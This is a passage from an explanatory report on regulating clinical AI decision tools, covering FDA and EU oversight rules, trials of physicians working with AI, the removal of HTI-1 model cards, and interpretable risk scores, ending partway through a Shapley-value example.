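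Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because FDA thinks the physician is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency also reasons that automation bias, or over-reliance on automated advice, increases under time pressure. A sepsis alert like the one for Mr. Hale is therefore a device, however clearly it displays its inputs. A tool that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk can fall outside FDA's requirements, but one that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours can't.

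FDA's 2022 guidance also excluded urgent decisions, but it did so under the criterion about recommendations. Critics objected that the statute did not mention urgency in that criterion. The 6 January 2026 version moved the exclusion to the independent-review criterion, and a reissue on 29 January deleted a leftover reference to it. Covington concludes that the policy is the same in practice and that FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

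FDA made a bigger change to its policy on tools that recommend a single option. In 2022 it expected a tool to offer a list of options, even where only one made sense. It now says it will not enforce device requirements for a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is similar to the assistant's advice to give Mr. Hale ceftriaxone.

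FDA's revision is reasonable where there is only one good answer, because a list padded with unsuitable drugs would not help a physician. It is hard to decide when that is the case, and Covington points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In practice, the developer makes the first judgement. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

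### Oversight as a duty in Europe

In the European Union, a physician's ability to check software does not exempt it from regulation. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include medical software that counts as a device and needs approval from an outside body. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions.

Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14, on oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse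 it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The European rules are more explicit than the American ones about the freedom to refuse, but less explicit about time. A hospital could argue that it has provided "support" without giving anyone extra time to review a recommendation.

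None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Tools already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* adds that the European Commission can now limit duties that overlap with existing product law.

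Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical software. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, says the European Parliament wanted to move the AI duties into device law, but the member states preferred parallel rules and prevailed. A separate reform has reopened the question. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change how the AI Act lists device law, and according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) it would make the device rules the primary framework. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German testing industry's association, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its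 members would gain from more testing, but the exemptions would affect the duties in Articles 13 and 14.

### The argument for physician review

American and European rules both assume that a physician can protect patients from a tool's mistakes. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The basis for the recommendation is visible to her.
2. She has time to examine it.
3. She can recognise an error when she sees one.
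4. She is free to refuse the recommendation.

Therefore, her review will stop errors before they reach the patient.

A physician can review a suggestion independently only if she can see the basis for it, has time to examine it, can recognise an error, and is free to refuse. Complete documentation doesn't help a physician who has ten seconds to read it, and even an expert with enough time can't intervene if the software places the order without her. Developers mostly control what she can see, while hospitals control her time and much of her freedom to refuse. Her ability to recognise an error depends on her training and the kind of error. These conditions are met fairly well when she reviews a routine suggestion in her own specialty, but they are harder to meet in three other cases.

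#### A sepsis alert at three in the morning

A physician covering several wards gets a sepsis alert about a patient she has never met. The alert lists the temperature, heart rate and laboratory results behind the score, so she can see part of its basis. But if the patient is in septic shock, guidelines recommend giving antibiotics within an hour, and she should not spend that hour reading about how the developer tested the score.

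A physician on call who receives an urgent alert should examine the patient. This does check the alert's conclusion, but not the reasoning behind it, and it would work just as well if the tool disclosed nothing. It would help her to know how often the alert is right in her hospital, but she has to have learned that beforehand. FDA's exclusion of urgent tools makes sense because she can't examine the software while on call, so someone else has to do it in advance.

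A physician's freedom to refuse a recommendation also depends on how the hospital sets up the alert. If the alert opens a set of orders for her to sign, refusing takes no more effort than accepting. If the orders go ahead unless she cancels them within ten minutes, she can miss the chance to refuse because she is busy with another patient.

#### A recommendation based on hundreds of trials

Suppose an assistant recommends a blood pressure drug based on 300 trials and links to every one. The physician can see all the evidence behind the recommendation, but reading it would take 100 hours at 20 minutes per trial.

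A physician can check the assistant's reading of the trials by opening a sample of them, but a small sample can easily miss errors. If the assistant has misread 5% of the trials, a physician who opens three has about a 14% chance of finding a misreading (1 − 0.95³). Opening ten raises the chance to about 40%.

Physicians already rely on clinical guidelines without reading the evidence behind them. A guideline panel has named members, publishes its methods and issues the same text to everyone, so thousands of readers can find mistakes. An AI assistant may write a summary for a single physician, and nobody else will check it. Directing her to a recent guideline or systematic review helps her more than giving her 300 links. FDA also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader.

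#### A score more accurate than the physician

The third premise is hardest to defend when the tool is right more often than the physician, because when she disagrees with it, she is probably wrong.

This problem is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgement with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. He also described an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the prediction because the formula doesn't include the injury. Mr. Hale's confusion was the same kind of fact, because it was missing from his chart.

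Experts tend to override a tool too often because they think a case is an exception, and these mistakes can cancel out the benefit of their review. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A physician who corrects half of the wrong ones prevents 50 errors. If she also replaces 50 of the right ones with something worse, there are still 100 errors. Her review reduces errors only if she wrongly rejects fewer than 50 of the 900 right recommendations, or about 5.6%.

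Suppose a better tool is right 980 times out of 1,000. If the physician still catches half of the mistakes, she prevents only 10 errors, and she cancels that benefit if she wrongly rejects just over 1% of the good recommendations. In general, review reduces errors only if *e × c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors she corrects and *f* is the share of good recommendations she wrongly rejects.

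The calculation unrealistically counts all errors equally, when preventing one fatal overdose is worth accepting many slightly worse choices of antibiotic. Still, it shows a gap in the argument for review. All four premises can be true, and the physician can catch many errors, yet her patients can end up worse off than if she had followed the tool. As tools improve, she does more good by looking for facts the tool lacked, like Mr. Hale's confusion, than by second-guessing how it weighed the facts it had.

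### Thirty recommendations a day

Suppose a primary care physician receives 30 recommendations in an eight-hour day. In four minutes, she can compare a recommendation's inputs with the chart, open one citation and consider whether it fits the patient. Doing this for all 30 takes two hours, a quarter of her day. If she spends one minute on each, she needs only half an hour but can do little more than read the recommendation.

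A physician reviewing 30 recommendations could spend four minutes on each of the six with the most serious consequences and 30 seconds on each of the other 24, for a total of 36 minutes. She would have to rank them by the harm a mistake could cause, because she does not know in advance which ones are wrong. A new prescription for a blood thinner would get four minutes, while a reminder about a flu vaccine would get 30 seconds.

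In an experiment reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), physicians using the language model GPT-4 made better decisions than physicians without it, but spent about two minutes longer on each written case, which would add about an hour over 30 cases. The extra time included writing questions and reading answers as well as checking them. A hospital that buys an assistant to save time, and schedules more patients on that assumption, may remove the time physicians need for review.

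### If she can judge the answer, why does she need the tool?

One objection to physician review is that a physician who needs the tool can't review its answers. According to this objection, a physician who can tell whether an answer is right could have produced it herself, so one who needs the tool can only approve the answer without knowing whether it is right.

The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Mr. Hale's physician might need 15 minutes to find a suitable antibiotic on her own. Once the assistant has suggested ceftriaxone, she can confirm in two or three minutes that it read his chart correctly, that the guideline it cites recommends the drug, and that his mild childhood reaction to penicillin does not rule it out.

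In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested a form of physician review. An AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted a diagnosis and plan, which a primary care physician then reviewed and could edit. Reviewing took less time than full consultations by physicians had taken in earlier work. Because the patients were actors and the comparison came from a different study, it is uncertain how much time review would save in a real clinic.

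The reply works best for errors in what the answer contains, such as a wrong dose, a misread paper or an outdated allergy, and less well for omissions. For example, ceftriaxone can also strengthen the effect of warfarin, though usually less than the drug it replaced, so Mr. Hale may need extra blood tests. If the assistant omits this, every statement in its answer can still be correct, and the physician will notice the gap only if she already knows about the interaction. She is also unlikely to discover that a developer chose the wrong outcome to predict, as happened with the algorithm that used costs to represent health needs.

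The other half of the dilemma has more force. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 British adults were given descriptions of medical situations. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third, no better than people without them. This was partly because they left out important details and partly because they did not pick the right suggestion from the conversation. Physicians know far more than these participants did. But clinicians often consult assistants about fields other than their own, and a dermatologist asking about heart failure is closer to these participants than a cardiologist is.

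### Physicians, AI and the two together

If review works as the argument claims, a physician using AI should do better than the AI alone. Most trials so far have not found this.

In the best-known study, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the physicians' scores, but GPT-4 alone outscored both groups. Part of the reason may be that the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the model, while the physicians were not trained to use it.

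Later trials found larger benefits for physicians. Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 physicians on treatment and management decisions, which often have no single right answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) designed a system for 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI before testing 58 of them with or without GPT-4o.

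| Trial | Task | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management | 36% | 43% | About the same as physicians with AI |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis | 43% | 71% | About 11 points above physicians with AI |

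The trials used different cases and grading, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In Everett's trial, the difference between AI alone and clinicians with AI was small enough to be due to chance. There was also no clear difference between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and those who saw it after (85% and 82%). This is a little surprising, given the worry that seeing it first undermines independent judgement.

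The pattern also appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate, which is consistent with the calculation about wrongly rejected advice.

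These results are evidence against the idea that a physician improves every answer she reviews, but they are weaker evidence for leaving her out. In a written case, someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. That work is much of a physician's job, and the part where she is most likely to have information the software lacks. Even with written cases, the physicians in Qazi's trial did better than the model in roughly three out of ten, often where context or a warning sign was important.

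Testing AI on real patient records brings experiments closer to practice. In a later version of the 2024 paper *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of emergency patients in Boston. Using only the information available at triage, o1 gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in about two thirds of cases, while two experienced physicians did so in roughly half. The physicians worked only from the same text and could not examine the patients. All of these models are also far behind today's, so the AI-alone scores probably understate what current tools can do, which leaves a reviewing physician less room for mistaken overrides.

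Studies in working clinics are more favourable to combining clinicians with AI, although they usually lack a group in which AI acts alone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an assistant based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes and decisions in the background and alerted them to possible errors. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant than among those without it. The study, in which OpenAI took part, found no clear difference in patient outcomes. It reversed the usual roles, since the software reviewed the clinicians' decisions, and clinicians formed their own judgements before seeing any advice.

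Another approach is to use physicians' time selectively. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. In the final results (Gommers et al., 2026), 1.55 women per 1,000 in that group developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test whether the software could safely clear low-risk scans by itself.

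## Disclosing how a tool was built

Disclosure is information about how a developer built, tested and paid for a tool. It is the same for every patient, whereas an explanation concerns one patient, and a physician could have either without the other. For example, Mr. Hale's physician could learn from a disclosure document that the sepsis score ignores readings more than 24 hours old, and she might learn from an explanation that his heart rate contributed most to his score of 68.

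Access to a tool's code or data can reveal more than a description of the tool. The Royal College of Physicians in London publishes every rule of its National Early Warning Score, which gives points for vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure. A nurse can add up the points by hand and see which total requires an urgent response. She could not check a large model this way from its weights, because nobody can follow them by reading. Data is more useful to researchers. Even a full description of the cost-based algorithm would not have revealed its racial bias, which researchers could find only by examining patients' records.

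### What HTI-1 required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

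For years, certified software has had to show the sources behind its decision support. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) dates the first such requirements to 2012, when most decision support consisted of rules based on guidelines. ONC (2024) extended them to predictive tools in its HTI-1 regulation, and developers had until the end of that year to comply. The health department wanted clinicians to have a consistent set of basic facts for judging whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

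HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training or example data and uses them to produce an output. Mr. Hale's sepsis score meets that definition, but the drug interaction warning does not. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the full requirement also applied only to tools the developer supplied as part of its certified software. If a hospital built its own score or bought one elsewhere, the record software only had to provide a place to enter the information. The rule did not cover a language-model assistant on a physician's phone at all.

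The rule required 31 "source attributes", in nine groups, for each tool it covered. Together they make up a model card. The entries below are for the invented sepsis tool in Mr. Hale's hospital, and a real card would be much longer.

| Group | Attributes | Entry on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and output | 4 | The record-software company made and paid for the tool, which gives a score from 0 to 100. |
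| Purpose | 4 | It warns nurses and physicians of possible sepsis in adults on general wards. |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Do not use it for children or in maternity units. |
| Development data and inputs | 4 | The data came from 210,000 admissions to three city hospitals. The tool uses age but not race. |
| Fairness in development | 2 | The developer compared error rates by sex and race. |
| External validation | 4 | The developer tested the tool at one hospital in another state. |
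| Performance | 5 | AUROC was 0.83 in the original hospitals and 0.77 in the other one. There is no study of patient outcomes. |
| Monitoring | 4 | The developer reviews performance every year. Local results are not available. |
| Updates | 2 | The developer refits the formula every two years. |

"Not available" was an acceptable answer for several items, including external validation and local performance. That answer is useful, since a hospital that learns nobody has tested a tool elsewhere knows what to ask next. But a developer could comply fully with the rule while providing little evidence that the tool worked.

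The card also leaves out much of what people decided when they designed and configured the tool:

| Design criterion | Does the card reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Patient coverage | Partly. It gives the intended patients, but not the wards where the hospital switched the tool on. |
| Inputs | Partly. It has to say whether the tool uses traits such as age or race, but not list every input or mention the 24-hour window. |
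| Sources | Mostly. It describes the patients whose records the developer used. |
| Predicted outcome | Not reliably. "Risk of sepsis" could mean the risk of receiving a billing code for sepsis. |
| Ranking | No. |
| Alert threshold | No. |
| Suppression rules | No. |
| Message wording | No, but the physician can read the message on her screen. |

The most serious gap is that the rule required a description of the output but had no separate item for the outcome the developer fitted the formula to predict. A card for the cost-based algorithm could have truthfully described its output as a risk score for finding patients with complex needs, without mentioning cost. An alert reader might have seen an accuracy figure and asked which outcome it was for.

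The funding item addresses hidden sponsorship like that in the Practice Fusion case, but only if the developer is honest. ONC's 2012 requirements already covered disclosure of the funding source for rule-based decision support, yet Practice Fusion ran its opioid alert for almost three years without naming the sponsor on the screen.

### How HTI-5 removed the requirement

ONC published its proposal to drop model cards on 29 December 2025, two days before the requirement was a year old. The proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, including the one for decision support. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It drops the model cards, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.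 GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from the federal audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it aims to reduce the burden on developers and expects easier certification to bring in more competitors and give hospitals and physicians more choice. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay by a physician, lists ONC's reasons for removing model cards in particular: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The proposal had also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

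ONC is probably right that few clinicians opened the cards, but HTI-1 had required access only for a limited set of identified users, whom the hospital could choose, not for every physician. Low use by clinicians is therefore weak evidence that the cards failed, particularly after such a short trial.

The cost argument is difficult to assess. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the government's estimate of total savings, which is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.544 billion). The estimate covers every change in the rule, so nobody can compare it with the benefits of model cards alone.

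FDA does not review exempt decision support tools. Its recommendations for these tools give developers a reason to keep supplying much of the information that HTI-1 required, but they are not binding. The nondiscrimination rule does not cover tools that are equally inaccurate for everyone.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed the proposal to remove model cards. Some argued that the main readers of the cards were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead.

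ONC's decision on another part of the proposal makes this harder to understand. ONC had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), reports that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to negotiate such features into a contract. They have just as little power to demand a model card. ONC could reply that an encryption feature protects patients whether or not anyone reads about it, while a model card helps only if someone reads and uses it.

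### Whether disclosure changes decisions

A model card can protect a patient only if it is complete and someone reads it, understands it, and makes a different decision because of it.

#### Complete information

The documents that developers published before HTI-1 were far from complete. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, examined the summaries that Epic, the largest American maker of hospital record software, supplied with 12 of its predictive models. They collected 220 items that developers should report under various guidelines. The median summary covered about 39% of the items that applied to it. This percentage is only a rough guide because some items matter much more than others, but information about external validation was often missing.

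Outside medicine, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) reports that developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, usually filled in the training section of their model cards but often skipped the sections on limitations and evaluation. Buyers need those two sections most, but developers have little reason to volunteer them, which is an argument for requiring them by law.

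FDA authorisation does not guarantee good public information either. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 authorised AI devices. Of these summaries, 93 did not report an evaluation at more than one site, and 59 did not give the number of patients tested. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the patients' race or ethnicity. Public information is similarly limited in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documents for 14 certified radiology products, and the median product provided 29% of the information the study looked for.

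These audits cover only public documents. FDA sees more than it publishes, and a hospital may receive more from the developer. The audits also mostly concern tools that analyse images, which were not the main focus of HTI-1. Even so, they suggest that developers are unlikely to produce complete model cards unless someone requires them to.

#### Readers

Clinicians say they want this kind of information. For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the tool's strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do, and whether it tended to be cautious or liberal in calling something cancer. They compared this to getting to know a colleague they might consult.

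They wanted most of it before they started relying on the tool. This fits ONC's observation that clinicians rarely open model cards during care. Mr. Hale's physician has no reason to read about the hospitals in the development data while deciding whether to order blood cultures, but she might read a one-page summary when the hospital introduces the tool. Sendak and colleagues (2020) designed a "Model Facts" label of about that length for a sepsis tool at Duke University's hospital. The label describes the tool's purpose and performance and warns against misuse.

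#### Understanding

A physician who reads a model card may still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai and colleagues (2014) asked 61 physicians, medical students and other staff at a Boston hospital how likely it was that someone who tested positive for a disease had it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce about 50 false positives and one true positive. Only 14 of the 61 answered correctly, and 27 answered 95%.

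Model cards can mislead readers about how often a tool's alerts are correct. A reader who sees the invented sepsis tool's sensitivity of 75% may not realise that only about 4% of its alerts would be correct on an ordinary ward. HTI-1 let developers choose how to report performance. A sentence such as "in a ward like yours, expect 23 alerts for every real case" would be much easier to use, though the developer would need the hospital's own figures to write it.

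#### A different decision

The best evidence that disclosure affects medical decisions comes from research on drugs. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 269 American internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated source of funding. When the stated funder was a drug company, the physicians' odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when it was the National Institutes of Health.

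A single line about funding can change what physicians say they would do, but it is less clear whether it improves their decisions. The physicians marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as poor ones. A funding line on a model card might likewise lead a hospital to reject a good tool because of who funded it.

A well-designed label can also help people choose better. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested a one-page "drug facts box" that showed a drug's benefits and harms in numbers. Among members of the public who saw the box for two heartburn drugs, 68% chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual advertisement text. The test had a clear right answer, and the page compared the two drugs directly. Model cards from two developers rarely allow such a comparison, because each developer tests its own tool on different patients.

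### Hospital committees as readers

The commenters who called hospital committees the real readers of model cards had a good argument, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose 30% of model cards are complete enough to reveal a serious problem. If a physician reads one card in ten, understands half of those she reads, and changes her decision on half of those she understands, the card changes her decision in less than 1% of the cases where it should (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5). A committee that reads every card, understands 80%, and acts on half of those catches 12% of the problems, and each catch protects every patient in the hospital.

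A committee can also make decisions that a physician can't. It could learn from the invented sepsis tool's card that the data came from city hospitals, keep the tool out of the maternity unit, and ask for a test on its own patients before switching on the alerts. It could later compare the tool's results with the AUROC of 0.77 on the card. Nonalgorithmic makes this last point and describes the card as a record of what the developer promised.

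The committee argument assumes that a hospital has people who can interpret the information. A large academic centre may employ data scientists, but in a small rural hospital this work may fall to a pharmacist and a busy medical director. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that hospitals and others in the sector asked the health department for help in evaluating AI tools. This was in June 2026, four months before ONC removed the requirement that would have given them some of the information they needed to do so.

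### What still applies

#### The nondiscrimination duty

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", from paper flowcharts to AI. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals, insurers and most physicians have had to make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

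The duty has survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same regulation that concerned gender identity, but it left this duty in place. A year later, ONC relied on the nondiscrimination rule to justify removing model cards.

HTI-5 makes the duty harder to meet. HTI-1 required developers to state whether a predictive tool used race, sex, age and similar traits, so a hospital could look this up on the tool's card. The hospital will now have to ask, and the nondiscrimination rule does not require a developer to reply unless the rule also covers the developer. What counts as a "reasonable" effort depends partly on a hospital's size and resources, so a small hospital may have done enough by asking, even if its supplier ignores the questions.

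The search for sensitive inputs also misses some of the worst cases. It would find a lung-function formula that adjusts for race, but not the algorithm that excluded race and was biased because it predicted cost. The general prohibition on discrimination would still apply to such an algorithm, but someone would first have to discover the bias.

#### Voluntary labels and guidance

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, publishes a template, the Applied Model Card. It covers many of the same topics as HTI-1, including purpose, funding, development data, known risks and performance. Developers fill it in themselves, and no law requires them to. Companies that sell AI helped write the template, which may make them more willing to use it but also gives them influence over what it leaves out.

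The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance with the coalition in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up a body to govern AI, ask suppliers about known risks and bias, monitor tools after installation, and report safety problems confidentially. This guidance is voluntary too. It could carry more force if the Joint Commission required it for accreditation, which hospitals rely on to show that they meet Medicare's standards. The European Union's AI Act will require comparable information for many medical tools, but not before August 2028.

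#### Contract terms

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. Hospitals could also ask for what HTI-1 left out. For a risk score, that would include the exact definition of the predicted outcome, every input and its time window, and the number of alerts to expect at each threshold. For a language-model assistant, it would include the sources, how the software ranks them, and the parts of the standing instructions that affect clinical advice.

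Records of how a tool performs in use can be more useful than a description of how it was built. The essay gives an example from insurance. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain records of the pilot. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total to 84%. The suppliers earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests. A label could have disclosed that payment arrangement, but calculating how often clinicians reversed the software's decisions required records of its use.

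Contracts provide the least help to those who need it most. A large health system can refuse to buy until it gets answers, but a small clinic usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Physicians who sign up for a free assistant on their own do not negotiate terms. What one hospital learns under a confidential contract also does not reach other hospitals considering the same tool.

### Trade secrets

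Developers object that disclosure would give away what they spent money to create. The objection is strongest for code, model weights and training data, which a competitor could copy, and much weaker for most of a model card. No one could rebuild a sepsis tool just from knowing that it predicts billing codes, had an AUROC of 0.77 at a second hospital and has never been tested in children. HTI-1 required descriptions of this sort but did not require developers to disclose code. Drug companies similarly publish a medicine's ingredients, trial results and side effects while keeping parts of the manufacturing process secret.

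Some design criteria fall in between. How an assistant ranks its sources may be the main thing that distinguishes it from a rival using the same language model. There is also a non-commercial reason to keep the ranking rules private. If drug companies knew exactly what the rules were, they could write their articles to rank higher.

A developer can address both concerns by showing the details to a hospital committee or an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then publish conclusions without revealing the rules, for example that the assistant does not favour sponsors' drugs in a set of test questions. This would protect the developer's methods while giving physicians a finding they could use. In one respect it would also be better than a card, because someone other than the developer would have checked the claim.

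Secrecy is harder to justify when the developer's commercial interest conflicts with the patient's. Practice Fusion's contract with the opioid manufacturer and its estimate of how much the manufacturer would earn from the alert were confidential business information, but prescribers needed to know both.

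## Explaining a single recommendation

Even with a complete model card, Mr. Hale's physician would not know why he scored 68. She would need an explanation of the score, and how good that explanation can be depends on the model's interpretability, which is how well a person can follow the steps from its inputs to its output.

Some models are simple enough that a physician can follow every step, so the model itself serves as the explanation. For more complex models, developers can add separate software that estimates how much each input contributed to the output. A language-model assistant writes out reasons and citations as part of its answer. These are very different evidence of how the software reached a recommendation, though on a screen each may look like a few lines of text under it. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that researchers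 have not agreed on definitions, and that "explainable" can refer to a simple model or to a computed explanation of a complex one.

### A score that a physician can add up

Suppose the hospital replaced its sepsis tool with a points-based score that has only four inputs. The score and the readings below are invented.

| Input | Points | Mr. Hale's reading | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.5 °C or higher | 2 | 38.9 °C | 2 |
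| Heart rate above 100 | 1 | 108 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 2 | 112 | 0 |
| White blood cell count above 12,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 1 |

His total, S, is 4 out of a possible 6. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˢ⁻⁴⁾) converts the total into a probability of sepsis, which is 27% for a total of 3, 50% for 4, 73% for 5 and 88% for 6. Staff could read these figures from a card on the wall instead of using a computer.

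The physician can see that Mr. Hale got no points for blood pressure. She knows that his usual reading is about 160, so it has fallen by about 48, and older international definitions of sepsis counted a fall of more than 40 as low blood pressure. If she gives him the two points for that, his total is 6 and his risk is 88%. That figure is rough, because the developer calculated the points from patients whose readings were below 100, but she knows which way to adjust and roughly how far. She can also see that confusion is not an input, so she has to weigh it herself. If a complex tool shows only "68", she can't tell which of these facts it has already counted.

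Physicians designed most of the scores they use by hand, but software can now find them in data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes programs that look for the model with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of items in the model,

where λ is the price of an extra item. If λ is 0.01, the program adds an item only when doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

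A simple score can still be a bad one. This score treats a blood pressure of 99 the same as 60 but very differently from 101. If its developer had fitted it to billing codes for sepsis instead of actual cases, a physician could not detect the mistake by adding up the points.

### What a feature-attribution method reports

Now suppose the tool that gave Mr. Hale a score of 68 is a model with too many interacting parts to follow. A feature-attribution method takes the difference between his score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

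Say the average score is 20 and, to keep the arithmetic short, Mr. Hale differs from a typical patient only in heart rate and temperature. The software runs the model four times, mixing his readings with typical ones:

| Heart rate | Temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 20 |
| His | Typical | 40 |
| Typical | His | 30 |
| His | His | 68 |

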